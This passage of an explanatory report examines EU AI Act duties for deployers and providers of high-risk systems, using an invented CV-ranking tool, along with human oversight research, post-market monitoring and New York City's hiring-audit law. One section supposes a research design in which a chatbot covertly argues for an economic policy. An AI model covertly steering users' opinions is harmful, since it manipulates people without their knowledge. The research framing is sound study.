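| Follow the provider's instructions | Keeps the tool out of dismissals if the instructions exclude them |
| Assign human oversight | Chooses recruiters with the competence, training, authority and support to overrule a ranking |
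| Check input data it controls | Uploads complete, current CVs for the right vacancy |
| Keep logs | Saves the tool's automatic records for at least six months |
| Monitor the system | Looks for the problems the instructions describe and informs the provider where relevant |
| Inform people | Tells applicants that it uses the tool in choosing between them |
| Suspend use | Stops if the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and alerts the provider and the authority |

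An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at the workplace. A public authority must register its use of such a system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

Several of these duties depend on the provider's instructions. Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions for the CV-ranking tool mention crashes and unreadable files but not selection rates, an employer can follow them and never compare how different groups fare. The duty to suspend use covers risks from using a system in accordance with the instructions. An employer that ignores the instructions and then discovers discrimination has broken a different rule, but on a literal reading the duty to suspend does not oblige it to stop using the tool.

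The minimum period for keeping logs, six months, is also short. At the invented rates, an employer would collect records on about 150 applicants in that time, 15 of them from the minority. If it recruits once a year, it might delete one year's records before the next round begins. However, Article 26 requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which for recruitment should arguably be longer than six months.

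The Act sets two standards for staff training. Article 26 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. The 2026 amendments weakened the general AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, organisations must support the development of their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

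### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess how their use of a system may affect people's fundamental rights. If a city council buys the CV-ranking tool, Article 27 requires it to set out, before first using the tool:

- where the rankings fit into its hiring process
- for how long and how often it will use them
- which groups of people this is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
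- how staff will oversee the tool
- what the council will do if harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

The council then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The council does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must give up the plan. Data protection law is stricter on this point. If an organisation's assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

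The last of the six items on the list covers what happens after harm has begun, and none of them expressly asks the council to consider a less risky alternative. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), urged the Commission to make clear that the assessment's main purpose is to prevent violations. A council that takes the assessment seriously will try to prevent them anyway, because it can hardly describe a serious risk to disabled applicants and then do nothing about it. But the form can also be completed by describing the risk, naming a complaints officer and going ahead with the system.

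The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider has already made. Reusing an assessment makes sense for a council with ten departments that hire in the same way, but it would make less sense for 20 councils to submit the same text from the provider, since their applicants and staffing differ.

A deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends a firmer rule, under which organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes, workload and complaints during use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, provider or context. The difference matters when the council does not know about a change, such as a new language model behind the CV-ranking tool, and so cannot consider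 it. Article 27 also does not make clear whether the council must send an updated assessment to the authority.

### Who must make one

Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. The first two groups must assess the Annex III systems they use, except those for critical infrastructure. A public hospital must therefore assess an AI system that selects its nurses, but not an AI scanner that falls under the product route.

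*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the assessment as mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems. That is an overstatement for recruitment, because most employers are private businesses. If a city council and a supermarket chain use the CV-ranking tool with identical settings, the council must make an assessment but the supermarket need not, even if it rejects more people.

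The rule depends on the type of organisation deploying the system, not on what the system is used for. A private company that provides public care homes would probably have to assess a hiring tool even when using it to recruit an accountant. Lawmakers had some reason to draw the line here, because fundamental rights bind public bodies directly and people often cannot get the same services elsewhere. But a jobseeker can also have little choice among private employers, especially if those employers use the same ranking tool.

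In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises this limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards. Private employers that profile applicants will probably still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information when they do so.

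Some councils may also have until August 2030 rather than December 2027, because the exemption for systems already on the market could cover an older tool that has not been changed.

### What changed in 2026, and the missing template

Under the 2024 text, if a data protection assessment already met some of Article 27's requirements, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" it. Lawmakers replaced this rule in 2026, and the deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. The official template must allow for this.

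The Article 27 assessment overlaps a good deal with a data protection assessment. For the CV-ranking tool, both would describe the hiring process, the applicants and the risk of discrimination. But a data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, while Article 27 starts from everyone the tool's use is likely to affect. The tool never processes the data of people who are put off applying, so an official who fills in the Article 27 form from the data protection assessment could easily leave them out.

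An assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights can start from the data protection assessment. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes software that assesses which fundamental rights each possible consequence of a system would affect and how, then uses the result to identify a remedy.

The official template is not finished. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office prepared a draft with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and published it on 16 November 2026. The draft comes with an explanatory notice on who must make an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also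 plans to offer as an online tool.

Catalan organizations have released their own tools before the official template is available. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reported that Catalonia's data protection authority had released a free desktop program in which deployers rate four risk indicators for each affected right. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in a 64-page document. That may suit a regional health service, but a small town hiring a gardener would struggle with it. Work done with these tools should still be useful, though deployers will have to transfer it to the official template.

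### Human oversight and automation bias

Both articles rely on people to catch the system's mistakes. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't require a second person to check a CV ranking.

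Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter with this bias may accept a poor recommendation, or overlook a good applicant because the tool did not recommend them. This can happen even to diligent recruiters, because it is usually sensible to trust a system that has been right many times, and they cannot tell in advance when it will be wrong.

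An American experiment tested whether people correct a biased hiring system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online, for 16 occupations from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which he was chosen.

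A participant who passed this check had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority. Each participant made the first choice without help and the next three with recommendations that the researchers had set but presented as coming from an AI system. Some recommendations were neutral, some had a moderate bias copied from the behaviour of three real language models, and some had a severe bias. The severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

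These were the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

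Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, departing from it by 9 to 15 percentage points across high- and low-status jobs. Thinking poorly of the recommendations gave only limited protection. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when the system was severely biased against those candidates than when it gave no recommendations.

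Some features of the experiment probably made people more compliant than professional recruiters would be. Participants knew that nobody would be hired, and most had little or no experience of hiring, though experience made no clear difference to the results. More importantly, the candidates had similar qualifications. If four people could all do the job, accepting the system's choice is a reasonable way to decide between them, so the experiment does not show that people would follow a recommendation to interview someone unqualified.

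The study shows a difficulty for human oversight under Article 14. A participant who saw the system recommend two white men for one vacancy had no good reason to object, because both were qualified. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of decisions. A recruiter who can override any single ranking may also be unable to see such a bias, and a reminder about automation bias will not show them how the rankings compare across many decisions.

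### When oversight helps

Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. In their own experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations between race and status. These participants tended to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype more often than other participants did, by up to 13%. This is a modest sign that preparation helps, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer should not rely on such a test.

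Research on child protection provides better evidence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who answered calls about suspected child abuse in an American county and decided which reports to investigate. A tool gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

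Unlike the participants in the hiring experiment, the call staff had information about the family that could contradict the score. A recruiter may find similar evidence in a CV if the tool has misread a foreign degree. But if the tool tends to favour one of two equally good groups, there is no such evidence in an individual file. Oversight is therefore a better safeguard against individual mistakes than against unequal treatment across many decisions.

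It also takes time. For 300 applicants, checking every CV takes a recruiter 50 hours at ten minutes each, or five hours at one minute each. An employer that bought the CV-ranking tool to save time has an obvious reason to prefer the shorter check, and Article 26 expressly leaves it free to organise its own resources. A quicker compromise is for recruiters to judge a random sample of CVs before they see the ranking. In the experiment, people who saw no recommendations chose from both groups at similar rates, so this would at least give the employer an opinion that the tool had not influenced.

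### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant, can ask the deployer to explain it if the deployer based it on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

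Suppose the CV-ranking tool places an applicant 214th out of 300 and the employer interviews the first ten. A useful answer would be more specific than "We use software to help select candidates". The employer would tell the applicant that nobody read CVs below tenth place, and that the tool gave a low score for experience because it did not recognise a former employer. The applicant could then point out the mistake.

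The employer can give that answer only if the tool shows the reasons for its rankings. The provider's instructions must describe such features only "where applicable", so a tool may not have them. Even with an explanation of their own ranking, an applicant would need other people's results to see that the tool ranks members of their minority lower on average.

Article 86 has the same uncertain starting date as the monitoring and incident rules. In practice, applicants probably can't use it until December 2027, when recruitment tools start to count as high-risk.

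### Do deployers know enough?

Nobody can yet judge how well Article 27 works, since the duty has not begun. The nearest evidence comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in employment, education, policing, migration and public benefits. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the findings. FRA (2025) concluded that many interviewees do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights involved remains low. The interviews are not a review of completed assessments, but they suggest that many first attempts will be poor and that the providers who might help are often no better prepared.

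A common objection to Article 27 is that deployers lack the technical knowledge to assess an AI system. Punzi and colleagues warn that when the provider of a recruitment tool uses an outside language model, gaps in its knowledge of the model also make it harder for the employer to oversee the tool. A council's personnel department, for example, cannot examine a model that its supplier does not fully understand.

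Most of the assessment requires knowledge of the council's own circumstances rather than technical expertise. Only the council knows that it will use the tool for 40 vacancies a year, that many of its applicants trained abroad, or that two recruiters will handle everything in August. The first three items in Article 27 require this kind of fact, which the provider could not supply however good its engineers were. The items on oversight and complaints also depend on how the council organises its work.

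This answers the objection for every item except the fourth, which covers specific risks. To judge how often the tool will wrongly rank a Syrian nurse too low, the council needs test results for people with similar qualifications. The provider is required to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and may never have tested the tool on this one. The council can insist on these figures much more easily before it signs the contract than afterwards.

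The people who make assessments may also lack expertise in fundamental rights. ENNHRI recommended that they have this expertise or ask for help. Applicants could supply some of what officials overlook. For example, talking to a local disability group might reveal in an afternoon that the council's online form cuts off explanations of career breaks, a problem that no test by the provider would have found. As *Proposing PaFRIA*, a proposal for assessments with public participation, points out, Recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but a recital does not by itself create a duty.

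Even a council with good data and helpful applicants assesses only its own use of the tool. It can check whether its 300 applicants are treated fairly, but Article 27 does not require it to find out whether the other 199 employers are turning down the same people.

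## Measuring effects after release

The company behind the CV-ranking tool is the only party that deals with all 200 employers, so it could find patterns that no single employer can see. Article 72 of the AI Act requires it to monitor the tool for as long as customers use it. How much it learns depends on what it chooses to measure and what data the employers are willing and allowed to send it.

### The monitoring system and the plan

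The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Providers therefore cannot just wait for complaints, which matters in recruitment because rejected applicants seldom know that they have anything to complain about.

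Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot. If the CV-ranking tool scores a chatbot's phrasing higher than a person's own, tests on older CVs will not have shown this.

Article 72 concerns performance and compliance, and does not mention effects on the people a system ranks. Article 9 can cover those effects, because it requires the provider to evaluate further risks that its monitoring reveals. But if the provider tracks only crashes, response times and unreadable files, its monitoring will not reveal discrimination. The better reading is that a provider that listed unequal treatment as a risk before release must collect data on unequal treatment afterwards, because it cannot otherwise tell whether its measures against that risk still work.

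The provider also has no clear right to the data it needs. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Employers must monitor the tool and inform the provider where relevant, but this duty falls well short of requiring them to send it a year of selection rates. A careful provider would specify the data it wants in the sales contract. The provider's own duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces and other law enforcement authorities.

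The provider must base this monitoring on a post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the first sale. Manufacturers of products such as medical devices may build the plan into the monitoring that product law already requires, if this gives equivalent protection. Banks and insurers have a similar option for credit scoring and insurance systems.

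### From a binding template to guidance

The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, and a list of what the plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments removed that power and instead require the Commission to publish guidance, including an optional template, by 2 September 2027.

In recital 41, the European Union gives two reasons for the change. It wants uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and it expects providers to benefit from being free to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. These reasons have some merit, because a template that suited both an exam-marking system and a surgical robot would have to be vague, and a company with a form to fill in may stop thinking once the form is complete.

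The argument against letting each company write its monitoring plan in its own way is that nobody can compare the results. If one vendor of recruitment software reports selection rates by ethnic group each quarter and another reports average customer satisfaction, a supervisor cannot tell which product treats applicants worse. Ferrario recommends standardised reporting on how well a system meets its requirements, so that authorities can compare results over time and between places of use. Writing its own plan also lets a company choose what evidence to collect. Burnat and Davidson point out that the scope of an audit can depend on which data, metrics and publication rights the parties negotiate, and a company that writes its own monitoring plan does not have to negotiate these terms.

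Requiring only a short list of core figures would have met most of the concern about flexibility. For systems that select people, the list could have consisted of the number of people assessed and the number selected, both in total and for each large group. The Commission can still put such a list in its voluntary template, and supervisors could then ask companies that leave out these figures to explain why.

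The guidance is due in September 2027 and the Annex III rules start in December, so a company that waits for the guidance will have only three months to write the plan, arrange the data with its customers and complete its conformity assessment.

### Why effects are harder to measure than performance

To measure performance, a company compares a system's outputs with known answers. It can check whether the CV-ranking tool read a date of birth correctly by looking at the CV. An effect is the difference between what happened with the system and what would have happened without it. For one applicant, we can write this as

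effect = Y(1) − Y(0),

where Y(1) is the outcome if the employer uses the tool and Y(0) is the outcome if it doesn't. Nobody ever observes both for the same person. An applicant whom the tool ranked 214th might have reached an interview if a recruiter had read the pile by hand, or might not.

Incident reports do not fill this gap, because they record only cases in which somebody noticed harm. The provider needs a comparison, and almost every obstacle to getting one has a known remedy, though the remedies have drawbacks.

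### Finding a comparison group

If the company releases the tool to every customer at once, it will have no employers without the tool to use as a comparison. It can compare results before and after the release, but the job market, the vacancies and the applicants will have changed too.

A staged rollout in random order solves this. Suppose the company draws lots, so that 100 employers start in January and the other 100 in July. By June, the share of minority applicants who reach the shortlist has fallen from 18% to 16% at the employers with the tool. That looks like harm. But at the employers still waiting it has fallen from 18% to 15%, because a weaker economy has brought more applicants for every job. Compared with them, the employers using the tool did one percentage point better. (These figures are invented, like all those for the tool.)

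The lottery is essential because the customers most eager to go first might differ from the rest in ways that also affect hiring, such as having larger personnel departments.

The main cost is the half a year's fees that the company gives up from half its customers. The employers who get the tool later must also record their results before they have anything to gain from doing so. The comparison ends in July, when every employer has the tool, and it is imperfect even before then because people whom the first 100 employers reject will apply to the other 100 and change their pool of applicants.

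To keep a comparison going after that, employers could rank applicants by hand for one in ten vacancies, chosen at random. Recruiters would have to do a lot of the work they bought the tool to avoid, but this is the only one of these arrangements that would still produce evidence in the fifth year.

The company should also record results at more than one stage. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into reading the CVs, turning them into numbers, scoring, drawing up a shortlist and the final human decision. If the company counts only who gets hired, it cannot tell whether the tool ranked minority applicants too low or the recruiters passed over well-ranked ones, and these problems would need different remedies.

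### The applicants nobody interviewed

An employer learns how well its hires perform but almost nothing about how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the data include outcomes only for the cases someone selected. A hiring tool can therefore reject many excellent applicants and still appear accurate if the people it recommended do well.

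The remedy is a random audit. Each year, every employer interviews five randomly chosen applicants whom the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers which candidates they are. Across 200 employers, this gives 1,000 interviews. Suppose the interviewers find 100 of these people suitable. About 10% of the tool's rejections would then be of suitable people, give or take two percentage points. The tool rejects roughly 48,000 applications a year, so between about 3,900 and 5,700 of them would be from suitable people.

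Five interviews are too few for one employer to draw a conclusion, so the audit works only if employers run it jointly. It takes each employer less than a week of one recruiter's time. It also takes applicants' time, so an employer should invite them only if it is prepared to hire them. Interviews are an imperfect test because interviewers have their own biases. Job performance would be the most reliable evidence, but few employers will hire people at random to measure it.

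A cheaper method is to have recruiters read a sample of CVs before they see the tool's ranking. This shows whether the recruiters and the tool disagree, but not which is right.

### Missing data on protected traits

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. CVs often reveal a person's sex and age, and data protection law does not treat either as specially sensitive. But many European employers never ask about ethnic origin, disability, religion or sexual orientation, and data protection law generally forbids processing this information unless an exception applies.

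Employers could run a voluntary survey and keep it separate from the application, but some people will decline, perhaps for reasons connected with the harm. An applicant who has faced discrimination before may be the least willing to tell an employer about a disability. If the people who answer are more confident and better qualified than those who don't, the survey will understate the problem.

A survey can also reach people who do not appear in the tool's own records, such as the older jobseekers described earlier, who stop applying because they expect a machine to reject them. Researchers could ask people registered with a public employment service whether they have given up on online applications, and why. Such a survey is expensive, and because it relies on people's own account of their motives, it can support an estimate of the effect but not a conclusive measurement.

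### How many applicants a comparison needs

Suppose employers shortlist 20% of majority applicants and 16% of minority applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8, exactly at the American warning threshold. The difference amounts to about one minority applicant a year at a single employer and 240 a year across all 200 employers.

By convention, researchers want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

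*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. The two selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. With rates of 0.20 and 0.16, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or about 1,440 people per group.

One employer has 30 minority applicants a year, so it would need 48 years. The 200 employers together have 6,000 and would need about three months. Other versions of the question take more or less time:

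| What the company wants to know | Minority applicants needed | One employer | All 200 employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a four-point gap? (equal groups) | 1,440 | 48 years | 3 months |
| The same, using all nine majority applicants for each minority applicant | 750 | 25 years | 6 weeks |
| The same as the first row, if the gap varies between employers | 1,900 | – | 4 months |
| The same as the first row, if only 40% of applicants state their ethnicity | 3,600 | 120 years | 7 months |
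| Did the tool itself change the gap by four points? | 5,800 | 190 years | 1 year |

The figure in the third row is based on the assumption that the gap varies between employers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the pooled comparison takes more than six months. The last row covers the question about effects. Answering it requires four groups of applicants instead of two, because the company has to compare the gap with the tool to the gap without it. Half the applicants must therefore go to employers that don't yet use the tool, or to vacancies where recruiters rank applicants by hand.

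An employer that tries to answer the question on its own may be misled. If five of its 30 minority applicants reach the shortlist, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If each of the 200 employers tested a fair tool at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would find a statistically significant difference by chance. Some of those ten might drop the tool, while the other 190 might mistake the lack of a significant difference for proof that theirs is safe.

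Pooling produces an average, which can hide large disparities. The hiring study of pymetrics found acceptable average results but large disparities in many individual positions. The company should therefore use the pooled data to decide whether there is a problem, then check how the results vary by kind of job, region and customer where there is still enough data for a meaningful comparison.

### Who holds the data

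The company could do this analysis in an afternoon if it had the data. But even when the tool runs on its servers, data protection law normally lets the employers decide what happens to their applicants' records, and the company may process them only on the employers' instructions. Employers also have reasons not to share the figures. Competitors would see how many applicants they reject, and the figures might be used in court as evidence that they reject too many people from one group.

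Customers also gain little from measuring if they cannot act on the result. In the numerical example in Burnat and Davidson's model, customers monitor about three times as much when changing supplier is cheap as when it is expensive.

Article 4a, the 2026 provision on using sensitive data to find and correct bias, removes one of the legal obstacles. Providers and deployers that rely on it must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access, use pseudonyms, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The 2024 text gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, but deployers such as employers can now use it too.

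The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) acknowledged that undetected bias can be a wider danger to the people concerned than the use of their data to look for it. But they asked lawmakers to restore the "strictly necessary" test, which the Commission's draft had loosened to "necessary", and lawmakers did so.

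Two features of Article 4a make it hard to measure the effects of a shared tool. One is a ban on letting "other parties" receive or access the sensitive data. An employer may record its applicants' ethnic origin and compare the groups, but on the natural reading it may not send those records to the company or to the other 199 employers. This rules out the pooled comparison, which would take three months, and leaves each employer to compare only its own applicants, which takes 48 years.

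The company may not count as another party when it only stores data on an employer's behalf. Data protection law excludes such service providers from its definition of a "third party", but Article 4a uses a different phrase. Even if the company is allowed to store the records, combining them for its own monitoring goes beyond storage.

The other problem is whether the company itself may check its live results for ethnic bias. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a refers to the duty in Article 10 to examine the data sets used for training, validation and testing. The broader permission in its second paragraph covers deployers of high-risk systems and everyone involved with other systems, but not providers of high-risk ones. Read strictly, Article 4a gives the company permission to look for ethnic bias in its training data but not in its live results. This would be strange, because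 Article 72 requires it to monitor those results, and Article 10 itself refers to outputs that influence future inputs. The company can partly avoid the problem because it retrains the tool each January on the previous year's applications, which makes them training data. A company that never retrains its product can't make this argument. The Commission should address the gap in its monitoring guidance.

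### Pooling totals instead of records

Employers can avoid the ban on sharing by sending totals instead of individual records. To test for a gap in selection rates, the company only needs to know how many majority and minority applicants each employer had and how many of each it shortlisted. These totals usually identify nobody, so they are not personal data. But they might identify someone in a small firm. For example, if an employer had one disabled applicant and shortlisted none, the totals reveal that this person was not shortlisted.

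A technique called secure aggregation hides the individual totals. For example, suppose three employers shortlisted five, four and six minority applicants. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one employer adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own. If the numbers are 17 for the first and second employers, 8 for the first and third, and 40 for the second and third, they send the company 30, 27 and −42. The company can't learn anything about an employer's total from its figure alone, but the three figures add up to 15, the correct combined total, because the random numbers cancel out.

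With 200 employers, the company might learn that together they shortlisted 960 of 6,000 minority applicants, but not any individual employer's figures. Because it couldn't tell which employers had the largest gaps, it might prefer totals for groups of 20 similar employers. The totals can also be kept after the underlying records are deleted. Without them, the rule on deletion would leave the company with nothing to compare next year's figures with.

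Totals cannot identify the people whom every employer rejected. Finding them requires linking individual applicants' records across employers, which is more intrusive than counting and harder to justify as strictly necessary. Rejection by every employer is the harm most specific to a shared tool, and European law therefore makes it the hardest to measure. An independent research body with access to linked records under a separate legal basis could measure it, as national statistics offices do for other sensitive subjects, but the Act does not provide for one.

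### Effects that build up slowly

Some effects take longer to appear than any sensible rollout would last. For example, recruiters may check a tool's decisions less each month, and those decisions may feed back into its training data only once a year. To measure such effects, researchers must follow the same people or organisations until the effects have had time to appear, and keep a comparison group throughout. This is difficult because people drop out, the product changes during the study, and the company may have replaced the version studied by the time the results arrive.

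A chatbot's effect on political opinions can fade, so it matters when researchers measure it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with statements on British political issues before and after a chatbot tried to persuade them. It compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Measuring only on the first day would have overstated the effect that remained after a month by a factor of more than two.

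The result also depended on the choice of comparison. In the same experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by only 2.9 percentage points more than a written message by an AI did. Both comparisons are correct, but the first shows whether AI persuasion works, while the second shows what conversation adds. The company would likewise have to decide whether to compare the CV-ranking tool with recruiters working unaided or with the keyword filter that many employers used before.

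These were single conversations, but people often fear that small influences from chatbots will add up. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people an ordinary chatbot and others one that covertly argues for a particular economic policy whenever the topic comes up, then comparing the two groups' opinions after eight weeks. To use invented figures, the covert arguments might move opinion by one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moves it by ten.

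Multiplying the effect of the single conversation by the number of weeks would have given a predicted shift of 80 points. Following people for the full eight weeks avoids that mistake, but the result would apply only to one policy and one period. The two treatments differ in openness as well as length, so comparing them would not show how influence grows with time. A persistent shift of one point could still matter in a close referendum if hundreds of millions of people used the same chatbot.

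Small effects also require large samples to detect. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison needs about 9,800 people in each group to detect a one-point shift reliably, by the same conventions as before. Researchers need far fewer people if they ask everyone's opinion beforehand and measure the change, which is another reason to start collecting data before release.

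An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so Article 72 does not require its provider to look for such effects. The article does require this of the recruitment tool's provider, but the company would need to plan the comparison before its first sale, and the article does not require it to do so.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, offers some evidence on what happens when the law leaves companies to measure bias in hiring tools. It forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

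The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people of one race or sex, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. For the CV-ranking tool, it would be 16 divided by 20, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. Auditors may examine other features of the tool but do not have to. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

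New York's rules address the problem of small numbers by letting employers share an audit that combines data from several of them, provided that any employer already using the tool contributes its own data. This is close to the pooled comparison the CV-ranking company needs. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on access by other parties might prevent employers from giving an outside auditor the same records.

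Very few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law doesn't cover it.

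Nearly all the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them. If so, the published audits include only selected cases, as do an employer's records of the people it hired.

Even willing employers had trouble getting good data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits under the law and listed data reliability and the inclusion of all demographic groups among the main challenges. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits, so they have an interest in better auditing, but we would expect the difficulties they name.

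The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to find the missing audits. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. It has promised improvements.

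The AI Act avoids some of these weaknesses. It places the duty to monitor on the provider, so 200 employers cannot each decide that the CV-ranking tool is exempt, and a provider cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice. But the Act is weaker on publication. New York requires employers to publish their results, so students could discover online that so many were missing. Under Article 72, the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the provider has no general duty to publish what it finds. Only the market surveillance authorities could find out if European companies measured very little, and they would have to ask.

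The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, nearly three years after the first audits were due.

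## Reporting serious incidents and correcting or withdrawing a system

Suppose monitoring shows that employers using the CV-ranking tool shortlist 16% of minority applicants and 20% of the rest, and that the tool causes the gap. (All figures for the tool are invented.) The company may then have to report this under Article 73 of the AI Act. If the tool no longer meets the requirements, the company must also correct, withdraw or disable it under Article 20. If the company takes none of these steps, a market surveillance authority can intervene, but only if it learns of the problem.

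### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

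The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. According to *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, the provider must do so immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

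| Kind of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
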